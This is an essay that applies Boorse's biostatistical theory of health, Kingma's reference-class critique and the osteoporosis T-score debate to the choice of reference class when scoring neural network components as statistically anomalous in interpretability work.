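# Choosing the reference class for statistical normality of network components

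## Normal function, reference classes and the parts of a network

A part of a system functions normally, on a statistical account, when it does what such parts typically do in some group, so whether it counts as normal depends on the group. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, gives the example of a woman whose testosterone level is normal for men. Doctors compare her with women and generally consider her diseased.

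Philosophers of medicine use the term "reference class" for the group against which a part's functioning is compared to decide whether it is typical. Researchers who study the parts of artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind current AI, also need a reference class when they call the behavior of some parts unusual.

### The biostatistical theory

The philosopher Christopher Boorse has defended a statistical account of health, the biostatistical theory (BST), since the 1970s. It counts a part as pathological when its contribution to survival and reproduction is statistically subnormal in its reference class. *Defining Dysfunction* (Schwartz 2007) reprints Boorse's 1997 statement of the theory, which has four steps. The reference class is "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", by which Boorse means an age group of one sex of one species. The normal function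 of a part is its typical contribution, within that class, to its owner's survival and reproduction. A disease is an internal state that reduces a functional ability below typical efficiency (Boorse adds a clause for limits that environmental agents impose). Health is the absence of disease.

Boorse has slightly changed his list of the traits that define a reference class. In 1977 it included race, so in Kingma's example, Tony Blair was healthy if his parts worked as they typically do in 53-year-old Caucasian men. In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, Boorse (2024) names only species, sex and age. Kingma objects that no fact singles out these traits over others.

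In this definition, the reference class determines both what a part's function is and how much of that function is enough. A heart pumps blood, makes noise, gives off heat and burns glucose, but on the BST only the pumping is its function, because that is what hearts in the class typically contribute. In another class the function may be missing. Schwartz points out that the female breast has the function of producing milk at certain times and the male breast never does. The class also affects what level is normal, since an 80-year-old's heart may pump normally at a level that would be abnormal at 20. *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease* treats these as separate problems, a qualitative one about which effects are functions and a quantitative one about levels. Boorse uses a single class for both, but a student of networks could reasonably use one group to settle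 what a part does and another to settle whether it does enough of it.

### The anomaly score and the cut-off

The question of level has a standard numerical form. Write x for the value observed in the part under study and R for the reference class. The anomaly score is the distance of x from the mean of the class, in standard deviations of that class:

z = (x − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

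Changing the reference class R can make a part's score go from unusual to ordinary, even though the part and its value x stay the same.

Schwartz's running example shows how much the score depends on the reference class. Mr. Smith is 70, and his heart's ejection fraction has fallen to 20%, compared with an average of 60%. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart pushes out at each contraction. Schwartz gives no standard deviation, but if it is 6 points among men of 70, Smith scores (20 − 60)/6, or about −6.7. If the class is instead men in hospital with heart failure, with an assumed mean of 25% and standard deviation of 8 points, the same heart scores about −0.6 and looks ordinary. Kingma similarly argues that if heavy drinkers had their own reference class, their damaged livers would count as normal. The spread of the class also matters. If the standard deviation among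 men of 70 were 20 points, Smith's heart would score only −2.

Statisticians meet the same difficulty outside medicine. In *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, Buchholz (2023) describes the general problem, which is that an individual belongs to several classes at once and the statistical evidence may differ between them.

Boorse counts only low scores as pathological. Anomaly detectors, the programs that look for odd values in data, usually flag both tails and treat +3 as seriously as −3. The disagreement is about what x measures. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, works through Boorse's own example, the thyroid gland. Normal blood levels of thyroxine, one of its hormones, run from 46 to 120 micrograms per liter, and levels above or below that range make people ill. But the thyroid's function is to secrete the right amount, so too much hormone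 and too little both count as low efficiency. Pathological values therefore lie in both tails if x is hormone level, but only in the lower tail if x is efficiency.

Reading the raw activity inside a network with a detector is like reading hormone levels. An unusually high or low value deserves a look, but neither by itself means that the part works worse. Hausman argues that a ranking by efficiency has to come before any statistics, and that only a goal can supply that ranking. For organisms, the goals are survival and reproduction. For a network, somebody has to name the goal, perhaps low error on the training task or usefulness to the people who run it. Until then, z measures how unusual a part is, not how badly it functions.

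Deciding where normal function ends on the scale is a separate choice, which Schwartz calls the line-drawing problem. Boorse says the line is conventional. Schwartz takes this to mean, for a bell-shaped distribution, a line somewhere near two standard deviations below the mean, and he objects that such a line fixes in advance how common dysfunction can be. Serious urinary trouble from an enlarged prostate affects more than 17% of men over 70, and hip dysplasia affects more than 30% of dogs in some breeds, both far more than the share that would fall below the line. In an imaginary population of 20-year-olds whose hearts all pump well, the lowest 1 or 2% would still count as dysfunctional. Schwartz would move the line according to how much a given level of function harms the organism's standard activities. Hausman thinks Boorse never needed a fixed percentage, because pathology is functioning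 significantly worse than the median for the reference class.

A statistical test of normality will flag some parts of a network as abnormal even when all of them work properly, just as it does with members of a healthy population. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. A check of 10,000 working parts would therefore flag about 230, or about 455 if it also counted unusually high scores. A stricter cut-off would flag fewer parts, but it would not correct for a badly chosen reference class, because the class determines the mean and standard deviation used to calculate the scores.

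### The parts of a network and where they come from

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that determine the arithmetic, and its activations are the numbers that pass through it on a particular input. A component is any part to which someone attributes a function, such as a neuron, which is a single unit with one activation, or an attention head, which carries information from one position in a text to another in current language models. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identified computation.

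Neurons and heads are easy to find, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that these parts often match no clean function. Many researchers now suspect that a network spreads each feature, such as a color or a topic, over many neurons. To recover the features, they use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, called latents. But the experimenter's settings affect the number of latents and how fine-grained they are, and nobody has a principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide up a network, and would judge a division by how useful it is for the purpose at hand. Researchers therefore have to choose which parts to measure before they choose a reference class.

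Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error on a body of data. The training recipe consists of the architecture (the layout of the layers and their connections), the data, the objective and the settings. Each run also involves random choices, such as the starting weights, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end in different weights. A checkpoint is the saved weights of a network at one point in training. Sibling checkpoints share an ancestor, as when different teams fine-tune the same base model by training it further on narrower data.

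*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends describing what a component does by reporting what makes it active, what happens after it is active, or preferably both. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) borrows two terms from neuroscience for these. A unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Most methods examine only activations, so they describe only the receptive field. To show that a unit influences anything, researchers then use ablation, removing the unit or replacing its output to see what changes.

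The x in the anomaly score can be an activation, a contribution to the output or the damage caused by ablation. A component may be typical on one of these measures and highly unusual on another. Ablation damage needs particular care because, when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate for the loss. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) compares this with findings in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing a song region disrupts singing at once, while a permanent lesion causes a deficit from which the birds recover. A small effect after ablation may therefore mean that the component contributes little or that other components compensate well for its loss. The amount of compensation also varies between inputs, so the damage measured on one input may not match the damage on another.

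### Varying the inputs or varying the networks

A component's values can be arranged in a grid with a row for each network and a column for each input, so that each cell holds the component's value in one network on one input. A reference class for a given cell can be collected in two ways. An input class is the rest of the cell's row, which holds the component's values in the same network on other inputs. A network class is the rest of the cell's column, which holds the component's values in other networks on the same input.

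The input class and the network class can give different scores for the same cell. In an invented example, an attention head puts 0.30 of its attention on an earlier name in a sentence. Over thousands of other sentences, the same head averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so it scores −2 against its input class. On this sentence, the matching heads in other networks average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the original head scores +1 against its network class. The most likely explanation is that the sentence is unusual and the head is working normally, though neither score is enough to show this alone.

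Boorse's reference classes correspond to classes of networks, since he compares Mr. Smith's heart with other men's hearts rather than with the same heart at other times. Inputs correspond loosely to the typical environments in his theory. Hausman distinguishes the environment, which stays roughly constant over a lifetime, from circumstances, such as a rainstorm or a heavy meal, which change by the minute. A single input is more like a circumstance, and the whole body of training data is more like the environment. Philosophers dispute how much either should affect what counts as normal function. On Hausman's account, physiologists deal with changing circumstances by judging a part's capacity, which is how it would respond across the range of relevant circumstances. On the grid, this means averaging each row over one fixed set of inputs and comparing the averages between networks.

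A reference class of networks also only works if their parts can be matched. Every man in Mr. Smith's class has a heart that is easy to identify, but an attention head in one network may have no counterpart in another. How often it has one depends on universality, the degree to which independently trained networks develop the same components or mechanisms.

Four groups are candidates for the class of a component:

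- The inputs on which the network trained make up an input class, and a component is anomalous against it when it responds as it seldom did on the training data.
- Other training runs, with the same recipe and different seeds, make up a network class whose members differ only by chance.
- Earlier checkpoints of the same network and its sibling checkpoints make up a class of relatives.
- Networks of other architectures make up the widest class, with untrained networks as a limiting case that shows what the layout alone produces.

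No published work appears to apply Boorse's reference classes to network components, so applying them here is an inference from the medical case. Machine-learning researchers who compare seeds or checkpoints usually have good practical reasons for doing so, but they do not defend a theory of normal function.

Philosophers who assign functions to the insides of networks have mostly not relied on statistical normality. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) base the function of a configuration of weights on its role in reducing the loss during training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) instead bases functions on the purposes for which people design, deploy and use the system, even when they know nothing of its parts. The paper draws a parallel with Roman concrete, which resists seawater because of mineral structures that the Romans could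 not have conceived of. Forming those structures was still the minerals' function. On either view, a component could malfunction in the same way in every network of its kind, which a purely statistical account has trouble allowing.

The proposal closest to Boorse's approach is about whole models. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) argues that AI research has no normal ranges like those medicine has for blood pressure. Jeong's experiments, which put 720 AI agents through a survival simulation, could show that one language model was more reactive than another but not that either was abnormal. To judge abnormality, Jeong proposes measuring how many standard deviations a model is from the mean for models of the same class, which is equivalent to the anomaly score. But Jeong's test for when a trait becomes a disorder compares a model with its own baseline and explicitly not with a population. A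 model that has been erratic from the start would therefore be far from the mean for its class but normal relative to its own baseline.

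## Whether facts fix the class: Boorse and Kingma

Boorse intends his theory to be free of value judgments, so that biological facts alone determine whether a part is pathological. But the answer depends on the reference class, so the theory is value-free only if facts also determine the class. Boorse thinks they do, but Kingma disagrees. A researcher who scores an attention head against the heads of other networks faces the same question of whether facts determine which networks to use.

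### Boorse's natural classes

*Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse 1977) starts from how physiologists write about function. A textbook's claim that the human lens focuses light on the retina is about a population, so a person with a cataract does not refute it. One lucky event also does not create a function. If a squirrel escapes being run over because its tail catches in a crack, defense against cars does not become a function of squirrel tails. A naturalist averages over many animals to arrive at what Boorse calls the species design, the typical arrangement of functional systems that keeps organisms of one type alive. Perhaps no single frog matches its species' design in every detail.

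Boorse argues that natural selection keeps species designs very constant except on evolutionary time scales. He is answering the worry that a species may have no single design because evolution works on variation. He adds that medicine relies on this constancy. A doctor who treats pancreatitis assumes that the patient has a pancreas near the stomach that secretes certain enzymes.

Boorse also has a test for when variation within a species calls for separate classes. Human blood type (A, B, AB or O) and iris color (blue, brown or green) enter a single design as lists of alternatives. Sex differences do not fit into such lists, because the female characters occur together and make up one coherent functional design, as the male characters do. Age works similarly, most plainly in caterpillars and butterflies. In humans, an infant's skeleton grows and an adult's does not, while adults produce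 sperm or eggs and infants do not. Boorse therefore divides a species by sex and age. Kingma counts race as part of the definition too, but the 1977 paper mentions it only as a factor that some contexts might require.

Rather than just listing favored traits, Boorse can use the species design to explain why hemophilia is a disease and the inability to regrow a lost limb is not, since humans typically clot but don't regrow limbs. The design also explains why a healthy person has to make insulin but not vitamin C. Boorse claims that doctors already use his reference classes. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, quotes Boorse's later statement that the medical concept of health "already exists as a target" for analysis, whereas rival concepts exist only in the minds of philosophers. Binney's counterexample is osteoporosis, which doctors diagnose in older women by comparing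 them with young ones.

### Three words that do not pick out sex and age

Kingma's example of heavy drinkers shows that Boorse's theory gives acceptable verdicts only if it uses acceptable reference classes, so Boorse has to explain what makes a class acceptable. He cannot exclude people with pneumonia on the ground that pneumonia is a disease, because his theory is an account of what a disease is and would become circular. He also cannot simply list the classes he wants, because he claims that facts support the list. Kingma therefore checks whether any term in Boorse's definition of a reference class, "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", admits men as a class and excludes people with Down's syndrome.

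Kingma considers three meanings of "natural." If it means occurring in nature, people with a given disease also qualify. If it means common, short-sighted people qualify, while some age groups have few members and queen bees are extremely rare, even though the queen bees' design should certainly count as a class. The classes might instead be natural kinds, meaning groups that exist in nature independently of how people sort things. She does not see how men could form a natural kind if people with Down's syndrome do not, since in both cases a genetic structure causes the visible features by which others recognize them.

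Requiring the class to be "uniform" does not settle the choice either. An anatomical atlas shows how men resemble one another and differ from women, and an atlas of pathology likewise shows the shared features by which doctors recognize diseases. People with a genetic syndrome can also resemble one another closely.

Kingma spends the most time on "design". If the design is whatever is innate, it includes some genetic diseases. It might not include age groups, since people in a way acquire their age, and some animals even acquire their sex. If the design is whatever the genes contain, it includes Huntington's disease as well as being male. One could also say that nature intended men and women but not blindness. Without a creator, this has to be a claim about evolution, and Boorse denies that evolution is relevant to physiological function and health. Even if he accepted that it was, he would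 need another reason to call sickle-cell anemia a disease, because natural selection maintains that too.

Boorse's best defense is probably his test of whether characters form a coherent design, which Kingma does not discuss. The characters of Down's syndrome also occur together, so co-occurrence alone will not exclude it. Boorse could emphasize that the design must be functional, and say that the characters of a female body work together for survival and reproduction in a way that the characters of a syndrome do not. But he would then be judging how well a set of characters works before he had a reference class to set the standard. The alternative, which Jakub Wiśniewski later proposed, is to judge the set directly by its effect on survival and reproduction.

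### The rival theory XST

To show what depends on the choice of reference class, Kingma invents a rival to the BST called the XST, which is identical except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. The two theories use the same facts about a gay man but classify him differently. On the BST, his reference class is all men of his age, and homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with statistically typical reproductive function. On the XST, his reference class is other gay men, among whom his functioning is typical, so he is healthy.

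Whether homosexuality is a disease then depends on whether sexual orientation may define a reference class. Kingma finds no fact that settles this. She concludes that the choice is evaluative and may reflect ideas about normal sexual attraction, so the BST presupposes the answer it appears to give. Boorse does defend classifying homosexuality as a disease, but he denies that calling a condition a disease makes it bad or gives anyone a reason to treat it.

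Kingma does leave Boorse the more modest claim that, once someone has fixed the classes, applying the BST to the facts of a case requires no further value judgment. Likewise, anyone given x and R will calculate the same anomaly score z.

Kingma's argument has two weak steps. First, she shows that several readings of Boorse's words fail and concludes that no empirical fact determines the reference classes, but a fact that nobody has proposed yet might do so. Second, she infers from the absence of a deciding fact that the choice is evaluative. People also choose between theories on grounds such as simplicity, which need not depend on whether they approve of the condition in question. Most replies attack the second step.

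### Medical usage and the definition of a mare

Kingma expected Boorse to answer that medicine happens to be about health as the BST defines it, and that other classes would give a different concept. Boorse made a version of this reply in 2014, which Werkhoven (2020) reports in *Health and Reference Classes*. He compares two theories of the word "mare", one defining it as an adult female horse and the other as an adult female mammal. Boorse says that the two differ only in their basic reference class, as the BST and the XST do. Everyone picks the first theory when asked whether an adult female pig is a mare, and no values seem to be involved. Boorse thinks medical usage shows in the same way that the BST is correct.

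Werkhoven, who sides with Boorse in the wider dispute, finds two weaknesses in the analogy. First, what counts as statistically normal depends on the class, but what counts as female is the same among horses as among mammals. Werkhoven is not sure that this difference defeats the argument. Second, anyone who understands the word "mare" knows that a mare is a horse, but someone can understand the word "disease" without knowing whether short-sightedness is one. Boorse could reply that he relies on how experts use the word, not on its definition. A critic would then say that the experts' usage may reflect the values of their profession, and that with other values they might have favored some version of the XST.

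Werkhoven still thinks the analogy shows that people can choose between two definitions that use different reference classes without making a value judgment. That seems right, but it helps most where usage is settled, and usage is not settled in the case for which Kingma built the XST. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973. Boorse discusses an account of disorder that requires harm and might justify that decision. He argues that if this account fits psychiatry, its failure to fit the rest of medicine casts doubt on psychiatry's status as a medical specialty. He may have good reasons for treating pathologists' usage as fundamental, but he cannot settle whose usage counts by appealing to usage.

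### What a definition means and what justifies it

Werkhoven's own answer to the circularity charge is to separate the meaning of a definition from the reasons for adopting it. A definition of disease is circular if a reader must already understand disease to understand the definition. The BST is not circular in this sense, because a person can learn what "statistically normal", "function" and "reference class" mean without knowing which conditions are diseases. Boorse does use known diseases to justify his choice of classes, but philosophers generally work this way. A theory of causation also has to fit clear cases of cause and effect, and nobody calls it circular for that reason.

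This answers the charge that the definition itself is circular. It helps less with the XST, because two theories can fit all the clear cases equally well and still disagree about a contested one. The clear cases then give no reason to trust either verdict.

Werkhoven also denies that values determine whether a condition is healthy or pathological. Cowpox could be welcome during a smallpox epidemic, and sterility could be a blessing to parents of a large family in a world without contraception, yet both remain pathological. People dislike being short without thinking it is a disease. On this view, health and disease are objective properties of organisms, and species, sex and age are the right classes because no others capture those properties. Werkhoven admits that this does not help someone who has to choose between the BST and an XST, and so adds criteria for choosing. The BST is simpler,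 because it uses one fewer trait, and it avoids ad hoc classes.

Simplicity is a weak reason for choosing a theory here, because a theory without sex or age would be simpler still. Werkhoven rejects such theories because they get clear cases wrong, so the choice depends mostly on fit with clear cases. For contested conditions, Werkhoven offers a rule: if it makes sense to ask whether a condition is pathological, that condition cannot define the reference class. For example, testing whether short-sightedness is a defect requires comparing short-sighted people with people who see clearly, not just with each other. The rule excludes sexual orientation from the XST, but Werkhoven argues that it permits Boorse's classes, since it would be strange to ask whether being a parrot, or being female, is pathological.

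The rule is a good one, but it relies on a sense of which questions are strange. Age is the difficult case. Werkhoven concedes that it makes some sense to ask whether being a certain age is healthy, and Binney reports that Boorse has allowed that biologists may not have settled whether old age is a proper stage of the human design. If that is a real question, the rule would stop old people from forming a class, and much normal aging could count as pathological.

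Hershenov's *A naturalist response to Kingma’s critique of naturalist accounts of disease* (2020) rejects Kingma's conclusion more broadly, arguing that neither the choice of goals (survival and reproduction) nor the choice of classes has to be circular, arbitrary or driven by values. Another defense of Boorse, *On the Limits of Kingma’s Critique of Boorse’s Bio-Statistical Theory*, argues that her case about uniformity involves a "decomposition fallacy", which usually means assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. Kingma's main point does not seem to need that assumption, since she only has to observe that people with a genetic syndrome can be as uniform a group as men.

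Amoretti and Lalumera (2021) give a more conciliatory response in *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?*, accepting much of what Kingma says but disputing its importance. In her later work, Kingma argued that it may be possible to describe the classes without appealing to values, but not to justify them that way. Amoretti and Lalumera reply that disease would then be no more value-laden than many other scientific concepts. They distinguish this weak dependence on values from the strong kind, in which harm or suffering is part of the definition of disease. This seems the most useful way to treat the dispute outside medicine, because it lets a researcher report objective scores while still requiring a reason for the choice of reference class.

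### A survival test for reference classes

In *A note on being healthy*, Wiśniewski (2012) tries to supply the missing fact. Wiśniewski would admit a natural class only if the features its members share do not reduce their prospects of survival or reproduction, judged against what is typical for the whole species. The test is counterfactual, so a class fails if its members would do better without the shared feature. Heavy drinkers fail because they would live longer if they drank less, and the same test excludes people with diabetes or Down's syndrome. The word "natural" is meant to exclude groups such as prisoners in the Gulag, whose poor prospects have social causes. Wiśniewski thinks sex and age both pass. Old people are often weaker, but on this view the mere passage of time does not weaken them.

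Kingma (2012), in a reply also titled *A note on being healthy*, first considers men. In nearly all societies men die at higher rates than women at every age, so being male lowers a person's prospects of survival and men would fail the test. Wiśniewski could set the threshold for failing above the year or two that men lose. But then the common cold, which hardly affects survival, could define a class, and people with colds would be healthy compared with one another.

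Her second objection concerns Wiśniewski's reason for admitting old people as a class, which is that their age does not itself cause their decline. Kingma doubts this, but argues that even if it is true, the same reasoning would admit classes defined by signs of disease. Glucose in the urine does not cause the symptoms of diabetes, so people with glucose in their urine would form an acceptable class. If nearly all of them had diabetes, the theory would count their condition as normal. Any excluded group can be readmitted this way if it is described by some harmless sign. Hepatitis patients, for instance, can be readmitted as people who see yellow.

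Dropping the requirement about causes would close that loophole but exclude some age groups altogether. These would include newborns as well as the old, because newborns also have higher mortality and cannot reproduce. A defender might accept that old age is a disease, but nobody wants to call being newborn one. Kingma points out that Boorse introduced reference classes because groups with different prospects can all be healthy. Requiring every class to match the species in its prospects works against that purpose. These counterexamples show that Wiśniewski's test fails as it stands, but not that every factual test would fail.

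### Boorse's three words applied to networks

Neither Boorse nor Kingma discusses neural networks in this exchange, so applying "natural", "uniform" and "design" to them is an inference from the medical debate. "Natural" and "uniform" seem to help as little here as they did in that debate. People make networks, and counting how often they make a certain kind would not identify the acceptable classes. A company may train a very large model only once, so its design is as rare as the queen bee's, but it is still a design. Uniformity is easy to find among runs of one training recipe, but networks that share a fault in their training data may be just as uniform.

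"Design" has a clearer meaning for networks than for organisms, because a training recipe is written before the network exists, while biologists have to infer the design of a species from its members. Two networks have the same design, in this sense, if they share a recipe. Networks also have real designers, so Kingma's difficulty with the intentions of nature does not arise. But the designers' intentions are not very detailed. A recipe specifies how many attention heads a network has, but usually not what each head will do. The circuits form during training, so a researcher who wants to know their typical form still has to examine several trained networks.

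A recipe also has many settings, such as the number of examples in each training step, the size of the steps (the learning rate) and the number of steps. Nothing in the recipe determines which settings can vary within one design and which separate one design from another. If every setting had to match, including the seed, the class would contain only reruns of a single network, with practically no spread to use in an anomaly score. Researchers therefore let something vary, most often the seed, and by convention they do not count it as part of the recipe. This convention is sensible because designers rarely care which seed they get, but they may care just as little about the order of the training examples or small changes in the learning rate.

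Boorse's test of coherence is more promising here than in biology, because a researcher can change one setting and train again. If the change affects a few components independently, the results could count as variants within one design, like blood types. If many components change together, the setting might define a second design, as sex does. But corrupted training data could also change many components together, and the test would give the damaged networks their own class. Wiśniewski's criterion would exclude them if it required that a class's shared settings not raise the loss. It would probably also exclude small networks, which tend to have a higher loss than large ones trained on the same data, even though a small network can work perfectly well for its size.

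A training setting can play the role that sexual orientation plays in the XST. Suppose a network trained with an unusually high learning rate has a head that contributes 0.30 to the correct answer on some measure. Across runs with the same architecture and data, nearly all at lower learning rates, the matching heads average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the head's z-score is −3. Among runs with the same high rate, the average is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so its z-score is −0.4.

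If the researcher suspects that the high learning rate damages heads, the second class conceals the damage, much as a class of heavy drinkers conceals liver disease. If the high rate belongs to a deliberately different training method, the first class may compare the head with parts that do another job. Werkhoven's rule settles the case where the learning rate is suspect, because a suspected cause of damage cannot define the class. But applying the rule requires knowing what the researcher is trying to find out, which the recipe does not specify.

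## Letting the purpose of the comparison choose the class

Boorse expects biology to supply the reference class, and Kingma thinks choosing one requires a value judgment. A researcher can also start with the question the comparison should answer and pick a class that answers it. On this view, the choice between Boorse's theory and Kingma's XST depends on what a doctor wants to know about the patient.

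Binney uses the osteoporosis example to argue that doctors already work this way. The disease weakens the skeleton and makes people prone to fragility fractures, which are breaks caused by a minor fall or knock.

### The T-score and the Z-score

X-rays revealed osteoporosis only once it was severe. In the 1980s, a new kind of scan (DXA) made it cheap to measure bone mineral density, the mass of mineral behind each square centimeter of the image. But doctors had no agreed standard for judging the results.

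In 1994, the World Health Organization (WHO) set a standard that expressed bone density as a T-score, which is the anomaly score with young adults as the reference class. The WHO defined osteoporosis in women past menopause as a T-score of −2.5 or lower. Bone specialists also use a Z-score, which compares patients with people of their own age.

The two scores can disagree about the same bone. *Sex-specific association between lumbar spine-total hip T-score discordance and all-cause mortality* gives a young-adult mean density of 0.858 grams per square centimeter for the neck of the thigh bone, with a standard deviation of 0.120, based on white American women aged 20 to 29. In an invented example, a woman of 80 has a density of 0.540, and women her age average 0.620 with a standard deviation of 0.110.

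T = (0.540 − 0.858) / 0.120 = −2.65

Z = (0.540 − 0.620) / 0.110 = −0.73

She has osteoporosis by the WHO's definition, but her Z-score is "within the expected range for age," which ISCD (2024), the professional society for bone-density measurement, defines as anything above −2.0. The two results are consistent because she, like most women of 80, has much less bone than a young woman.

Doctors chose the T-score, which compares patients with young adults, for older patients because they wanted to predict fractures. Bone density falls and fracture risk rises with age, so high risk is common among old people, and comparing them with each other hides it. If densities follow a bell curve, a cut-off of −2.5 against people of the same age flags 0.6% of every age group, whatever its fracture rate. With the invented figures, the same cut-off against young adults flags about 29% of 80-year-old women.

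Some doctors complain that the WHO turned many older women into patients overnight, and Binney reports that members of the public in a focus group found it strange to leave age out of "normal." But the critics mostly worry about overdiagnosis, and what counts as overdiagnosis also depends on what the diagnosis is for.

### One standard for women and men

The WHO's treatment of men is harder to reconcile with Boorse's theory. Since 2007, it has used young women as the reference class for men aged 50 and over. This was a change in the field's view. *Consensus Development Conference* records that ISCD's experts were still using a male database in 2003.

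The scan produces a flat image, so men's larger bones show more mineral per square centimeter. Yet men and women with the same measured density have about the same risk of fracture. Suppose young men average 0.930 with a standard deviation of 0.135, and a man of 70 has a density of 0.580. He scores −2.6 against young men and −2.3 against young women. With a male class he would be diagnosed with osteoporosis, while a woman with the same density and about the same risk would not. Binney thinks the choice of class was decided by an ethical intuition that people with the same risk should get the same diagnosis.

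Scanners from different manufacturers give different bone density readings for the same patient, so doctors need a reference class to make results comparable. A T-score compares each reading with those of young women measured on the same type of machine, so the young women serve partly as a unit of measurement.

The WHO even considered a reference class of patients who had already broken bones, with the cutoff two standard deviations above their mean bone density. Anyone below the cutoff would have resembled those patients. It dropped the idea because people who break bones and people who don't overlap widely in density, although the same overlap limits the T-score. It settled on a T-score of −2.5 largely because about 30% of women past menopause fell below it, close to the share who would eventually have a fragility fracture.

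### Children

In *Reference-Class Problems Are Real*, Binney (2024) found that physicians who look for low bone density in children adjust for puberty, bone age (how mature the skeleton is), body size and muscle mass, as well as species, sex and age.

Official guidance supports part of this. ISCD's *Pediatric Positions* (2019) bars T-scores from children's reports and recommends adjusting the scores of short or slow-growing children. In *Pediatric densitometry*, Magallares, Malouf and colleagues (2025) corrected the spine scores of 103 young patients for height, which changed the classification of 7% of them. Five were no longer classed as having low density, and two were classed that way only after the correction.

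Adjusting for height mostly corrects a measurement error, since small bones look less dense on a flat image than they are. Adjusting for puberty is riskier because a chronic illness can both delay puberty and weaken bones, so comparing a sick child with other late developers could hide the damage. For a healthy child who is merely late, the same comparison prevents a false alarm. The doctor therefore has to know whether illness is delaying puberty before choosing the reference class.

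Binney concludes that physicians calibrate their classes by what they already know about health and disease, so the classes cannot be the foundation of that knowledge. A defender of Boorse could answer that some fact may still make a class the right one, even if physicians need prior knowledge to find it. This reply is fair, but a defender who makes it gives up Boorse's claim that species, sex and age are enough to determine the class.

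### Boorse's reply about old age

Boorse doubts whether old age is a proper stage of human life, which gives him an answer to the osteoporosis case. If old age is not a proper stage, young adults are the natural reference class for everyone older, and the T-score would fit his theory.

The cost is that menopause would become a disease, and Boorse admits that medicine does not seem ready to call it pathological.

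His reply also does not explain the treatment of men, because sex remains a basic division in his theory, and it does not fit the timing. ISCD prefers Z-scores for men under 50 and T-scores from 50 on, so a man's comparison group changes on his fiftieth birthday from men his own age to women in their twenties, although his biology does not change that day. A convention about when to start looking for fracture risk explains this change much better.

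### Purposes in the study of networks

Researchers who compare networks face a similar choice. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that studying a phenomenon across random seeds implicitly treats each seed's details as noise. They want researchers to choose explicitly which kinds of variation matter for each question, and then test those choices.

Their example is data attribution, the attempt to find which training examples are most responsible for a behavior. Examples that come late in training have more influence. One method retrains on reshuffled data to measure an example's average effect over many orders. Another holds the actual run fixed and measures the example's effect on this particular model, including the effect of when it came. Both are sensible, but they measure different things, and Biderman and colleagues complain that published work often confuses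 them.

They want a theory of why training produces the behaviors it does, so seed-specific details are mostly a distraction for them. They argue that if different neurons take part in a mechanism from one network to the next, then "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description. But a company about to release one model may care a great deal about neuron 347, because its customers will never use the networks trained from other seeds.

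The disagreement between T-scores and Z-scores is easy to reproduce in a network. Suppose an attention head helps a model notice the word "not" and contributes 0.40 to the correct answer on some measure. In other runs of the same recipe, the matching heads average 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the head scores −0.5. Among networks that read medical notes reliably, the matching heads average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the same head scores −2.5.

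An engineer who wants to know whether this training run went wrong should compare it with the other runs, and that comparison gives no cause for alarm. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the model should compare it with reliable networks, because a weakness that every run shares is still a weakness. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model also resembles using a T-score.

The hospital's comparison needs the kind of evidence that already supports the T-score. Binney reports that fracture risk roughly doubles with each standard deviation of bone density below the young-adult mean. Few comparable records exist for network components. Biderman and colleagues describe one step toward them, a study in which researchers trained hundreds of small models and correlated the models' attention patterns with their behavior on unfamiliar kinds of input. Without such a study, nobody knows whether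 a component's score of −2.5 predicts any errors.

A hospital can also take the simpler option of running the model on a thousand notes and counting the mistakes, whereas a doctor can't break a patient's hip to see how strong it is. Component scores are therefore most useful for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to observe in testing.

### Whether a purpose fixes one class

The reference class didn't have to be young women. A T-score of −2.5 corresponds to a density of 0.558, which scores about −2.76 against the invented young men. A rule that diagnosed everyone below −2.76 against young men would therefore pick out the same patients. To track fracture risk by density alone, doctors needed one standard for everybody, so they had to avoid combining a fixed cut-off with a class that changes with the patient's age or sex.

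*The Choice of Normative Pediatric Reference Database Changes Spine Bone Mineral Density* reports that, in children with leukemia, the choice of database changed Z-scores but not the relation between bone density and spinal fractures. The same arithmetic applies to networks. For a fixed R, the anomaly score rises steadily with x, so if a researcher scores matching heads from twenty networks against the same R, their order is the same whatever R is. The choice of class matters when the researcher sets a cutoff for what counts as anomalous or scores different networks against different classes.

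The purpose alone does not settle where to draw the line. Doctors now often use FRAX, a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of fracture from density and other factors such as age, smoking and earlier fractures. An American foundation recommended treatment at a risk of 20%, whatever the patient's age. The British guideline group for years set its threshold at the risk of a woman of the same age who had already had a fragility fracture, which was 7% at 50 and 34% at 90. A woman of 50 with a risk of 10% therefore qualified only in Britain, and a woman of 90 with a risk of 25% qualified only in America.

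The British group later capped its threshold at 20% from the age of 70. Researchers in Lebanon proposed nearly the reverse, a fixed threshold until 70 and a rising one afterwards. All of them wanted to prevent fractures, but they differed over cost and how much unnecessary treatment to accept.

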